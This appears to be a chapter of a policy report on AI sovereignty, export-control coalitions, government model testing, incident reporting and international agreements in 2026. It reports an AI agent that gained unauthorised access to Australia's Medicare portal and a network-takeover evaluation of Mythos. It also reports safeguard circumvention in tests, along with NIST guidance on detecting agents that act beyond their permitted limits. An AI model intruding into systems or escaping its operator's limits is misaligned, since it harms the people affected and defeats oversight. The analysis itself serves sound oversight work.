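When the US order of June 2026 cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, foreign governments saw that Washington could take away a leading model within hours. Indian agencies and companies had only just received early access to Mythos. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, had announced a deal for 50,000 Claude licences a week before the order (Das and Aryan, 2026, *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*). In Britain, Baroness Kidron asked in the House of Lords whether dependence on American companies had become a national security weakness (Computer Weekly, *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*).

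The immediate damage was limited. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that other Claude models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. The head of one Indian security company said that losing Fable would hardly matter, although losing Mythos was a setback. Governments worry more about a longer, broader cut-off during a trade dispute or a war.

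Proposals in India included a fund of $5 billion a year, according to *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026). Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, supports domestic research but would not ask the government to spend tens of billions of dollars on frontier models. He wants the government to make sure Indian organisations adopt smaller open models, including Chinese ones, according to *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (The Indian Express, 2026).

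A hypothetical calculation supports Vembu. Suppose foreign models are worth $20 billion a year to a country, and a programme to match them would cost $10 billion a year. If the country had no substitute, a year-long cut-off would cost it $20 billion, so the programme would be worth its cost as insurance only if the chance of a cut-off were at least 50% a year. If open-weight models could provide 80% of the value, the loss would fall to $4 billion, and the programme would cost more than it saved even if a cut-off were certain.

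The calculation leaves out what a domestic industry would earn in normal years. It also fits commerce better than defence, because lost output is not the only harm when an intelligence system fails during a war. Eric Leandri, who runs the Emirati company Aleria, told The National that the UAE needs "sovereign AI", systems under national control, for about 30% of its uses. He sells such systems, so his figure may be high, but a government can reasonably separate the uses that must continue if foreign access is cut off from those that can wait. For the critical uses, it can keep tested open-weight models on its own servers and train staff to switch to them. That costs much less than building a frontier developer, though the fallback will be worse than the best foreign model.

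Baroness Lloyd, replying to Kidron for the British government, said that Britain should build technologies that others cannot do without. A partner would then have something to lose by cutting Britain off. But few countries have anything as hard to replace as ASML's machines, which took decades to develop.

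## Alliances and supply-chain coalitions

The United States also relies on ASML's machines, Taiwanese factories, South Korean memory and Japanese chemicals, and it could not soon replace any of them at home. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has six to 59 manufacturers. A few governments acting together can therefore cut off a rival's chip supply. But if one of them keeps selling, the others' restrictions may achieve little.

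Earlier in the supply chain, China is the largest refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%, according to International Energy Agency data in The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. Any coalition that excludes China will still have to buy refined minerals from it until members build their own refineries.

### How coalitions form and break

A leading state can attract partners by offering investment, military protection or access to its technology, and it can threaten those that refuse. The United States offered chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia if they accepted security conditions. It can also threaten foreign manufacturers with the foreign direct product rule. Its military alliances with Japan and South Korea give both governments a reason to cooperate even when a chip control costs their companies money.

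Coalitions often suffer from free-riding, in which a country benefits from a restriction but leaves others to pay for it. Suppose American companies sell China $10 billion of chipmaking tools a year, and foreign competitors could replace 80% of them. If only the United States bans sales, its companies lose $10 billion, China loses tools worth $2 billion and the foreign competitors gain $8 billion. To make the ban effective, the competitors' governments would have to ban sales too, costing their own companies that $8 billion, even if those governments consider China less of a threat than Washington does.

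A coalition can also lose partners by sorting them into tiers. The AI Diffusion Rule put India, Singapore and the UAE in its middle tier, and all three objected to being kept at least a generation behind the frontier, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*.

Other partners fear dependence. In June 2026 the State Department hosted dozens of governments in Washington to promote AI cooperation while the Commerce Department was barring foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the coalition, defended a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing the most advanced models, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). He said this approach protected partners from attack, but a partner could accept that reason and still want a second supplier.

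### The Dutch and Japanese equipment controls

The longest test of allied cooperation has been over exports of chipmaking machines. Since 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own equipment exports and asked the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar controls. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines that September. DUV is an older technology, but factories can still use it to make advanced chips by exposing each layer several times.

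In return, both allies kept control of their own licensing. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking tools in December 2024, it exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan. Cooperation also exposed the allies to retaliation. China announced its restrictions on gallium and germanium three days after the Dutch government published its rules.

The Dutch rules took effect 11 months after the American ones and left out many DUV models, so Chinese factories had time to stock up and could keep buying the older machines. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that Chinese buyers' share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* puts China's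 imports of immersion machines, the more capable kind of DUV machine, at roughly 90 a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of such machines.

SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, uses DUV machines to make Huawei's AI processors. Industry insiders estimate that only about 40% of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80%, so SMIC needs twice as many wafers for the same output. The allied controls have therefore made Chinese AI chips more expensive and kept China from the most advanced processes, but they have not stopped it from adding capacity.

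The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would set allies a deadline for adopting comparable controls instead of relying on persuasion. They would have 150 days, with a possible 90-day extension, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*. If diplomacy failed and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict the foreign machines itself, along with repairs and software updates at designated Chinese factories. The threat is credible because ASML's light sources come from its subsidiary in San Diego.

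Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed agreed to include it in the annual defence package. Congress had not yet passed the package. If the bill became law at the end of December, the full negotiating period would last until late August 2027. At the recent rate, China could import about 60 more immersion machines in that time.

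The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) describes other European objections. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch lawmaker, complains that Washington wants to block sales of European machines to China while letting American companies sell AI chips there. His complaint would be much weaker if Congress also passed the AI Overwatch Act, a bill in the same package that would restrict Nvidia's sales. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, raises a problem that the package would not solve: Europe's main security threat is Russia, and Europeans suspect that Washington is accommodating it.

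Supporters of a wider ban argue that lithography is the hardest part of chipmaking for China to copy. ChinaTalk's interview with Nick Brown, co-founder of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, presents the case that China could approach or even reach parity with the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade if imports continue at this rate. Critics answer that a ban would hurt other industries, because China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. ASML also earned 19% of its revenue in China in the first nine months of 2026, and such sales help pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead. Chinese toolmakers have already raised their share of the home market from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter.

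The case for tighter controls is much stronger for factories that make AI chips than for those that make ordinary ones. But the same machines can serve both, so a rule limited to AI-chip factories would work only if officials could check where each machine went and what it produced. ASML's service engineers are well placed to notice both, and a complete ban on servicing would keep them out of the factories.

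### Pax Silica and the American AI Exports Program

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to coordinate the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to models. Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States signed first, according to Tom's Hardware. By November 2026 the coalition had 26 signatories, including India, the UAE, Qatar, Germany and the Philippines. The Netherlands, at first a "non-signing partner", joined despite the dispute over ASML. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, has not signed but endorsed the coalition in a separate joint statement with the United States.

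Signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* intend to cooperate on investment security, reduce "excessive dependencies" and try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The text sets no quotas, deadlines or penalties. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* describes the declaration as a statement of serious intent that lacks the binding force of a treaty.

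On 15 November ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full. It defines the technologies and infrastructure that members should protect together and provides for working groups. The Netherlands, Germany and the EU did not sign it. Singapore signed on the same day that BIS announced new licence requirements for chips going there. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that members discussed what the working groups could deliver within six months.

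The coalition has produced few physical results so far. In March, the State Department announced that it intended to provide $250 million, about as much as the four largest technology investors spend in three hours. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent. It also found no confirmed award for a cargo-checking system in Panama, for which the department had proposed up to $50 million. A planned industrial hub in the Philippines would process minerals and make components, but the two governments did not sign the agreement during President Trump's November visit, according to Head Topics' *Marcos Confirms No Pax Silica Signing During Trump Philippines Visit* (2026). Protesters object to the hub's demand for water and energy and to foreign influence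 over strategic industries.

At the June summit, 35 countries signed a declaration that favours pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The declaration could make it harder to use the Pax Silica coalition for safety. Belfield, for example, proposes that chip-producing countries supply advanced chips only to states whose regulation of frontier AI meets an international standard. The coalition includes most of the governments that could enforce such a condition, but its leaders have organised it around the opposite policy.

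The American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, is more commercial. The Commerce Department invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data-centre services, models and applications, and the government helps with diplomacy and finance. Pax Silica members get help with their purchases. The Atlantic Council notes that foreign companies appear ineligible to join the groups selling the packages. In February 2026 the White House announced a National Champions Initiative to include them, but the Commerce Department's guidance in March did not mention it. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Helberg said that American-led systems must become the global default. Partners that joined to reduce their dependence on China may not want to depend on the United States instead.

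### AUKUS and China's coalition

Military partnerships can share more sensitive technology because they have fewer members and stricter security rules. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States formed AUKUS in 2021, mainly to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Its second pillar covers AI, autonomous vehicles, quantum technology and other advanced capabilities. In April 2023 the three countries tested a group of drones in England that could detect military targets, and during the trial they exchanged AI models and retrained the models in flight. In 2024 the United States exempted much of its defence trade with the other two from licensing. These are practical results, but they concern specialised military systems and give Australia and the United Kingdom no share in an American frontier model.

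China has built a larger and looser group. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and China launched it in Shanghai a year later with 29 founding members. According to The Standard, it has since grown to 37 members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam. Under the slogan "AI for All", it promises developing countries a voice in governing AI. China can also offer members capable open-weight models. Its offer is more attractive to Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia because they face the chip licence requirements that BIS added in November. But China has much less computing hardware to offer than the United States.

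### Building advanced AI together

Several states could also build frontier models jointly. Many proposals take CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. Twelve European states founded it in 1954. Each member has one vote on its council and contributes in proportion to national income. In November 2025 the European Commission committed €107 million to a modest scheme of this kind, a pilot called RAISE that pools computing power, data and researchers for AI in science. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a much more ambitious global consortium, which would be the only body permitted to develop advanced AI.

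CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results and bars it from military work. A laboratory that built dangerous models could not publish its results, and its members might not accept a ban on military work. CERN spends well over a billion Swiss francs a year, less than the four largest technology investors spend in a day.

Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, allied governments and companies. It would start with an agreement on a pilot project, grow if the pilot succeeded, absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. States and companies would join to get access to chips. Belfield argues that such a project could be safer and more legitimate than one controlled by a single company or country. He also expected frontier training to become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states. The richest companies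 have since shown that they can pay, so the case for the partnership now depends mostly on safety and legitimacy.

A third model is Intelsat, which Western states set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The American member began with 61% of the votes, enough to block important decisions, but passing them also required support from members with at least another 12.5%.

| Model | Who would govern | Who would pay | Who would hold the weights |
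|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | States with one vote each | Members, according to national income | The laboratory |
| Intelsat | States with votes in proportion to their investment | Members, according to their shares | The jointly owned organisation |
| US-led partnership | The US government, with a role for allies and companies | Governments and companies | A few heavily guarded sites, probably mostly American |

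The location of the weights may matter more than members' votes. If the data centres are in the United States, a future president could seize them or cut off the allies, regardless of the agreement. Members could encrypt the weights and divide the key so that, for example, any three of five governments would have to agree to unlock them. But a data centre must decrypt the weights to run the model, and the host state could then try to copy them. Keeping a full copy in every member state would protect the allies better but give thieves more targets.

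A joint project would probably reduce rivalry among its members. Its effect on China is much less certain, because under Belfield's plan the allies would pool their chips and researchers for years before seeking agreements with adversaries. China's foreign ministry objected to "exclusive groupings" when ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which mainly set up working groups (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). A shared frontier laboratory would give Beijing a stronger reason to pool its own resources.

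Including China from the start could avoid this, and there is a precedent. China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. The project has survived the war in Ukraine, but the members originally planned to start the machine in 2016, and research is now due to begin in 2034. Rivals can tolerate such delays in fusion because none expects a quick military advantage from it. *International AI Institutions*, a review by the Institute for Law & AI, warns that proposals based on organisations from decades ago may underestimate how much global politics has changed. States now often prefer to extend existing institutions or sign non-binding agreements.

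### What smaller states can offer

A state without a frontier developer can bargain with anything that a larger partner needs and cannot quickly replace. By that test, the Netherlands and Taiwan have the strongest assets, though Taiwan can hardly threaten to withhold its chips because it needs American military protection. Australia has minerals, the Gulf states have energy and capital, and India has engineers. Israel emphasises its experience in defence and cybersecurity, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. Sites for data centres are easier to replace, because a company that dislikes one country's terms can often build in another.

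Mineral producers can ask for refineries and training in return for their ore, so more of the income stays at home. The Atlantic Council recommends that Pax Silica set up a fund for this purpose. States that host data centres could ask for a guaranteed share of the capacity. Any buyer could ask for several months' notice before a supplier withdraws a model, which would give hospitals and ministries time to switch.

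Some states keep ties with both the United States and China. Kazakhstan belongs to Pax Silica and to China's organisation. Within days of signing the San Francisco Declaration, Australia agreed to hold an AI dialogue with China, and Singapore's prime minister discussed cooperation with Chinese leaders on AI in health care and manufacturing. These ties give the states alternatives, but may also make the United States more reluctant to share its most sensitive technology with them.

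Smaller states could also negotiate together. A country that buys $1 billion of AI services a year from a developer with $50 billion in annual sales has little influence over it, but ten such countries would account for a fifth of its revenue. They could jointly demand outside testing or protection against sudden cut-offs. The developer's easiest response would be to offer one of them a better deal for leaving the group, so the members would need to commit to common terms before negotiations began.

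## Testing, incident reporting and information-sharing

A government that wants outside testing, whether as a regulator or as a customer, needs skilled testers and access to the model. It also needs to hear about failures that its own testers did not see. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes information-sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, from incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority that a particular kind of event has happened.

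The information flows in three directions, each with its own protections.

| Flow | Content | Usual protection | What the receiver can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to state | Unreleased models, test results, software flaws, incidents, safety methods | Confidentiality terms, secure facilities, limits on use | Run its own tests, prepare defences, ask for a delay, investigate |
| State to developers and infrastructure operators | Test results, confirmed flaws, warnings, recommended practices | Secrecy until a fix is ready | Repair software, strengthen safeguards, change how they train models |
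| State to state | Test methods, joint results, warnings | Agreements between governments, or publication if the findings are harmless | Repeat the tests, warn its own operators |

### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the Trump administration began work on a response. President Trump called off a first signing because he did not want to slow innovation, then signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June.

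Officials first develop classified benchmarks, which test how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before any other partner receives the model. The government and the developer then choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. These partners get the model early so they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The order does not specify when the public should get the model.

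Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order disclaims any power to require a licence. There is no penalty for declining to take part, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, expected that a developer that declined might find it harder to win government contracts. The order is also narrow, since it does not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon unless the model is also good at hacking. Because the benchmarks are secret, the law firm Ropes & Gray warned that developers might not know in advance whether a model would qualify.

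### How the review has worked so far

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but refused to publish it or say who had seen it. The framework leaves out open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). OpenAI submitted its Astra model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive". Outsiders cannot check his description, because neither the government nor the company has to release the results or even say that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

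The government had started reviewing releases before the framework existed. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials approved a wider launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no developer could regard such a request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The think tank opposes Trump on much else, but the order of events supports its argument.

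Some commentators defend the secrecy. A columnist in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* thinks officials have few settled methods to hide and really want an early look at capabilities useful for attack and defence. Critics mostly accept that the tests themselves should stay secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that officials have long published export-control thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping their assessment methods classified. They could do the same for AI by naming the hacking skills that trigger a review and setting a time limit.

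A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would make the review compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and would also check whether a model could help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. A compulsory review could therefore protect developers from delay better than the present voluntary one, which has no published deadline for a decision.

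### Passing warnings to those who can act on them

The order also called for a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, because AI models now find flaws faster than people can sort and fix them. The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) manage it. A senior official told reporters that one aim was to stop different teams from wasting effort on the same flaws (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

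Gold Eagle receives reports of software flaws, checks that the flaws are real and removes duplicates. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, reports that meet CISA's requirements then become cases in VINCE, an existing platform the agency uses to coordinate disclosure. The software's maker can write a patch before attackers learn of the flaw, and operators can install the patch.

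Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix vulnerabilities (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and confirming flaws faster gives them more work without more time to do it. Experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had promised too much but that the scheme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

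Companies also have legal reasons to hesitate before sharing information. A litigant might subpoena what they submit. A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information may protect participants from liability and antitrust claims, but Ropes & Gray advises them to confirm that it covers what they share. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says companies still need to consider liability and confidentiality before joining.

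After Anthropic announced Mythos, the British government urged businesses in an open letter to rehearse their response to a serious attack, according to PoliticsHome. In two pilot projects since then, it has used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in official systems.

### What government testers measure

Britain set up the first government testing body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in 2023. It tests models before and after release, and developers cooperate voluntarily, according to a minister's answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

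AISI's December 2025 trends report gave combined results from tests of more than 30 models (techUK, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). The models had far surpassed PhD-level experts in some areas of chemistry and biology, MLex (2025) reported. Testers could still get around every model's safeguards, although this took 40 times as long as it once had. The institute also publishes some results on named models, but ministers will not give regular updates on what it is testing (for example, Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*).

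In April 2026 AISI published its test of Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos. AISI had built a simulated company network that took 32 steps to take over, from first reconnaissance to full control, and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 across the ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

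With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent, by the usual statistical standard, with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The simulated network also had no security staff looking for intruders, so the result applies more to poorly defended companies than to banks. The result was still useful because no earlier model had finished the chain even once.

The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until this autumn. Its best-known publication, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The finding mentioned earlier about weak defences against hidden instructions came from this evaluation. When the testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied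 with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The centre has since stopped publishing its research. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) found that it had $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and no permanent head. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had asked the staff to report to it informally. That might bring the centre more money and attention, but it also lets political appointees soften findings about companies they favour.

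Government testers have no standard way to test agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. A tester who does not read every step can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way, such as breaking into a computer system.

Private evaluators could do some of this work. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. But a company can restrict or drop an evaluator it hires.

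### The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to files on a web portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public later that month. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it one of the first known cases of a rogue AI agent hacking a public agency.

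OpenAI took 32 to 91 days to discover the incident, depending on the exact dates in June and August, and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Reporting laws address only the second delay, because their deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident. The table applies three such deadlines to the earliest and latest possible dates of discovery. The European deadline comes from the voluntary code of practice and covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

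| Rule | Time allowed | Report due if OpenAI learned on 1 August | Report due if OpenAI learned on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 4 August | 3 September |
| EU code of practice | 5 days | 6 August | 5 September |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 16 August | 15 September |

OpenAI's notice would have missed the New York and EU deadlines on any of these dates. It would have met California's deadline only if OpenAI had learned of the access on or after 26 August.

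But none of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. New York's law was not yet in force, California's definition of an incident leaves out most break-ins that injure nobody, and reports under all three go to the regulator's own officials. Australian law puts reporting duties mainly on the organisation that suffers a breach. Operators of critical infrastructure, for example, must report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours of becoming aware of them. But a victim cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed, and the developer may be the only party that knows about it. A useful law would therefore require the developer to warn the victim directly, wherever the victim is.

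American agencies have recommended this but not required it. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for companies that train or test agents, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's limits. A "near-miss" is an event with a foreseeable risk of such an incident. Under these definitions, if a hacker tricks an agent into an attack, that is not a control incident, because the agent was following someone's instructions.

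Under the practices, companies should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, then voluntarily share details with CAISSI and an NSA centre. To discover incidents sooner, they should keep logs that agents cannot alter and plant "canaries" that raise an alarm if an agent leaves its permitted area. They should also verify their containment before restarting. Lawyers who summarised the practices expect courts to use them as a benchmark for reasonable care. Japan's testing body, Japan AISI, similarly assumes that incidents are inevitable. It warns that a company unable to see what its system did may have to suspend far more of it than necessary.

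Developers have less reason to report freely when a report can become evidence, as OpenAI's count of lost agents did in California's lawsuit. Aviation has partly solved this problem. Since 1976 pilots and controllers have reported mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes names before sharing the lessons. If the error was unintentional and the report arrives within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty. Accidents and crimes are not protected. A similar system for AI could protect reports of near-misses but not of actual break-ins, so the Medicare case would still have led to an investigation.

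### Sharing between governments

The United States launched an international network of testing bodies in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members exchange methods and test models together. In one exercise, led by Singapore, they translated more than 6,000 prompts to see whether two models behaved as safely in nine other languages, from Kiswahili to Telugu, as in English. Safeguards were often weaker in the other languages. This kind of work suits a network because a single member would have struggled to find native speakers to judge all the answers, and because it requires less trust than sharing a secret model.

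In late 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The network has no power to obtain a model from a developer or to act on a result, so each institute depends on its own government's laws and relationships. The EU can demand access to models but has few people to evaluate them. Britain has many evaluators, but developers have no legal duty to give them access.

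In September 2026, Anthropic left Britain's AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time, withholding its Mythos 5.1 model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that an official told Politico the government wanted to secure US systems first. AISI had still tested Astra before its release.

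On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access to models after talks with Washington (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). The institute was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan admitted that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), nobody outside the process knows whether the secret American framework restricts sharing with foreign governments. Allies could protect themselves by writing access into an agreement with a notice period. The United States and China have agreed only on a channel for discussing incidents, which requires no access to models.

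The International AI Safety Report shares knowledge much more widely. According to a letter from Britain's technology department, DSIT, thirty nations supported the idea at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, in England, and Britain commissioned the report and housed its secretariat in AISI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the report. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The second report groups the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society, such as job losses.

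The report reviews published research and does not recommend policies, so governments that disagree about regulation can use it more easily. A ministry in a country without its own testers can use it to learn what researchers know and where they disagree. But it cannot include what developers and testing bodies keep secret, and a yearly report quickly becomes outdated. Two shorter updates came out between the full editions to reduce the delay.

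### When sharing causes harm

Information that helps defenders can also help attackers. On 2 December, American agencies announced that AI developers had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat and did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. A bank reading the statement learns that it should speed up its upgrades, but not which systems to replace first. If the agencies had named the systems, hackers would also have known where to look.

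An unpatched software flaw is more likely to leak as more organisations learn of it. Suppose each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it. With ten recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 1%. With 1,000, it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. A clearinghouse should therefore tell the software's maker first and everyone else when a patch is ready. Publishing test results can also be risky. A testing body can safely publish that a model helps novices with a dangerous experiment, but not the instructions that the model gave. Even a score alone can do harm if it convinces a rival that it is falling behind and must speed up development.

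Governments can also misuse the information they receive. The NSA both defends networks and breaks into foreign ones, and when it reports a flaw for repair, it loses the ability to exploit it. It once withheld a flaw in Microsoft Windows to use in its own operations, and hackers stole the tool that exploited it. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it by May, when the WannaCry attack used the same flaw and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Researchers at the Atlantic Council found evidence that the reports also reach China's main civilian intelligence service, which runs hacking operations.

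Early access has commercial and political value too. The government helps choose the trusted partners without published criteria, so it could favour companies that support it. The Center for American Progress imagines the government giving a new model to one party's national committee before an election but not to the other's. A government that owns shares in one developer, or runs its own laboratory, would also learn rival developers' methods during a review.

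The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which ones meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, because they have cleared staff and take no money from developers. It also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. These changes would make errors and favouritism easier to detect, but they would not stop the NSA from using a model's discoveries in its own operations. Congress could forbid that and let an independent inspector examine the agency's records. Foreign developers would need at least these protections before giving the NSA an unreleased model, and Ropes & Gray expects that their own governments might object even then.

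## Treaties and other agreements between states

Allied testing institutes can share results largely on trust, but rivals need to know exactly what each side has promised. If a promise limits something valuable, they also need to know whether the other side is keeping it. Most AI agreements so far limit very little, which is one reason governments could reach them.

### How far agreements bind

| Kind of agreement | Example for AI | What a government must do at home | What happens if it doesn't |
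|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries and the EU recognised the risks of frontier AI | Almost nothing | Embarrassment |
| Political commitment | American-led declaration of 2023 on military AI, which more than 50 states endorsed | Change its own orders, training and reviews | Partners trust it less and may drop their own promises |
| Technical channel | US-China channel for AI incidents | Appoint staff, collect reports from companies and decide when to warn | The other side stops answering or stops warning |
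| Treaty | Council of Europe convention on AI | Ratify it and bring national law into line | It breaks international law, though often no court can enforce the duty |

States usually join a treaty in two steps, signing and ratification. A government that signs shows support and accepts a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but it is fully bound only once it ratifies. In the United States, ratification needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so in the new Senate at least 11 Republicans might have to join the Democrats. A president can avoid that vote with an executive agreement if existing law lets him carry it out, but his successor can usually abandon it just as easily.

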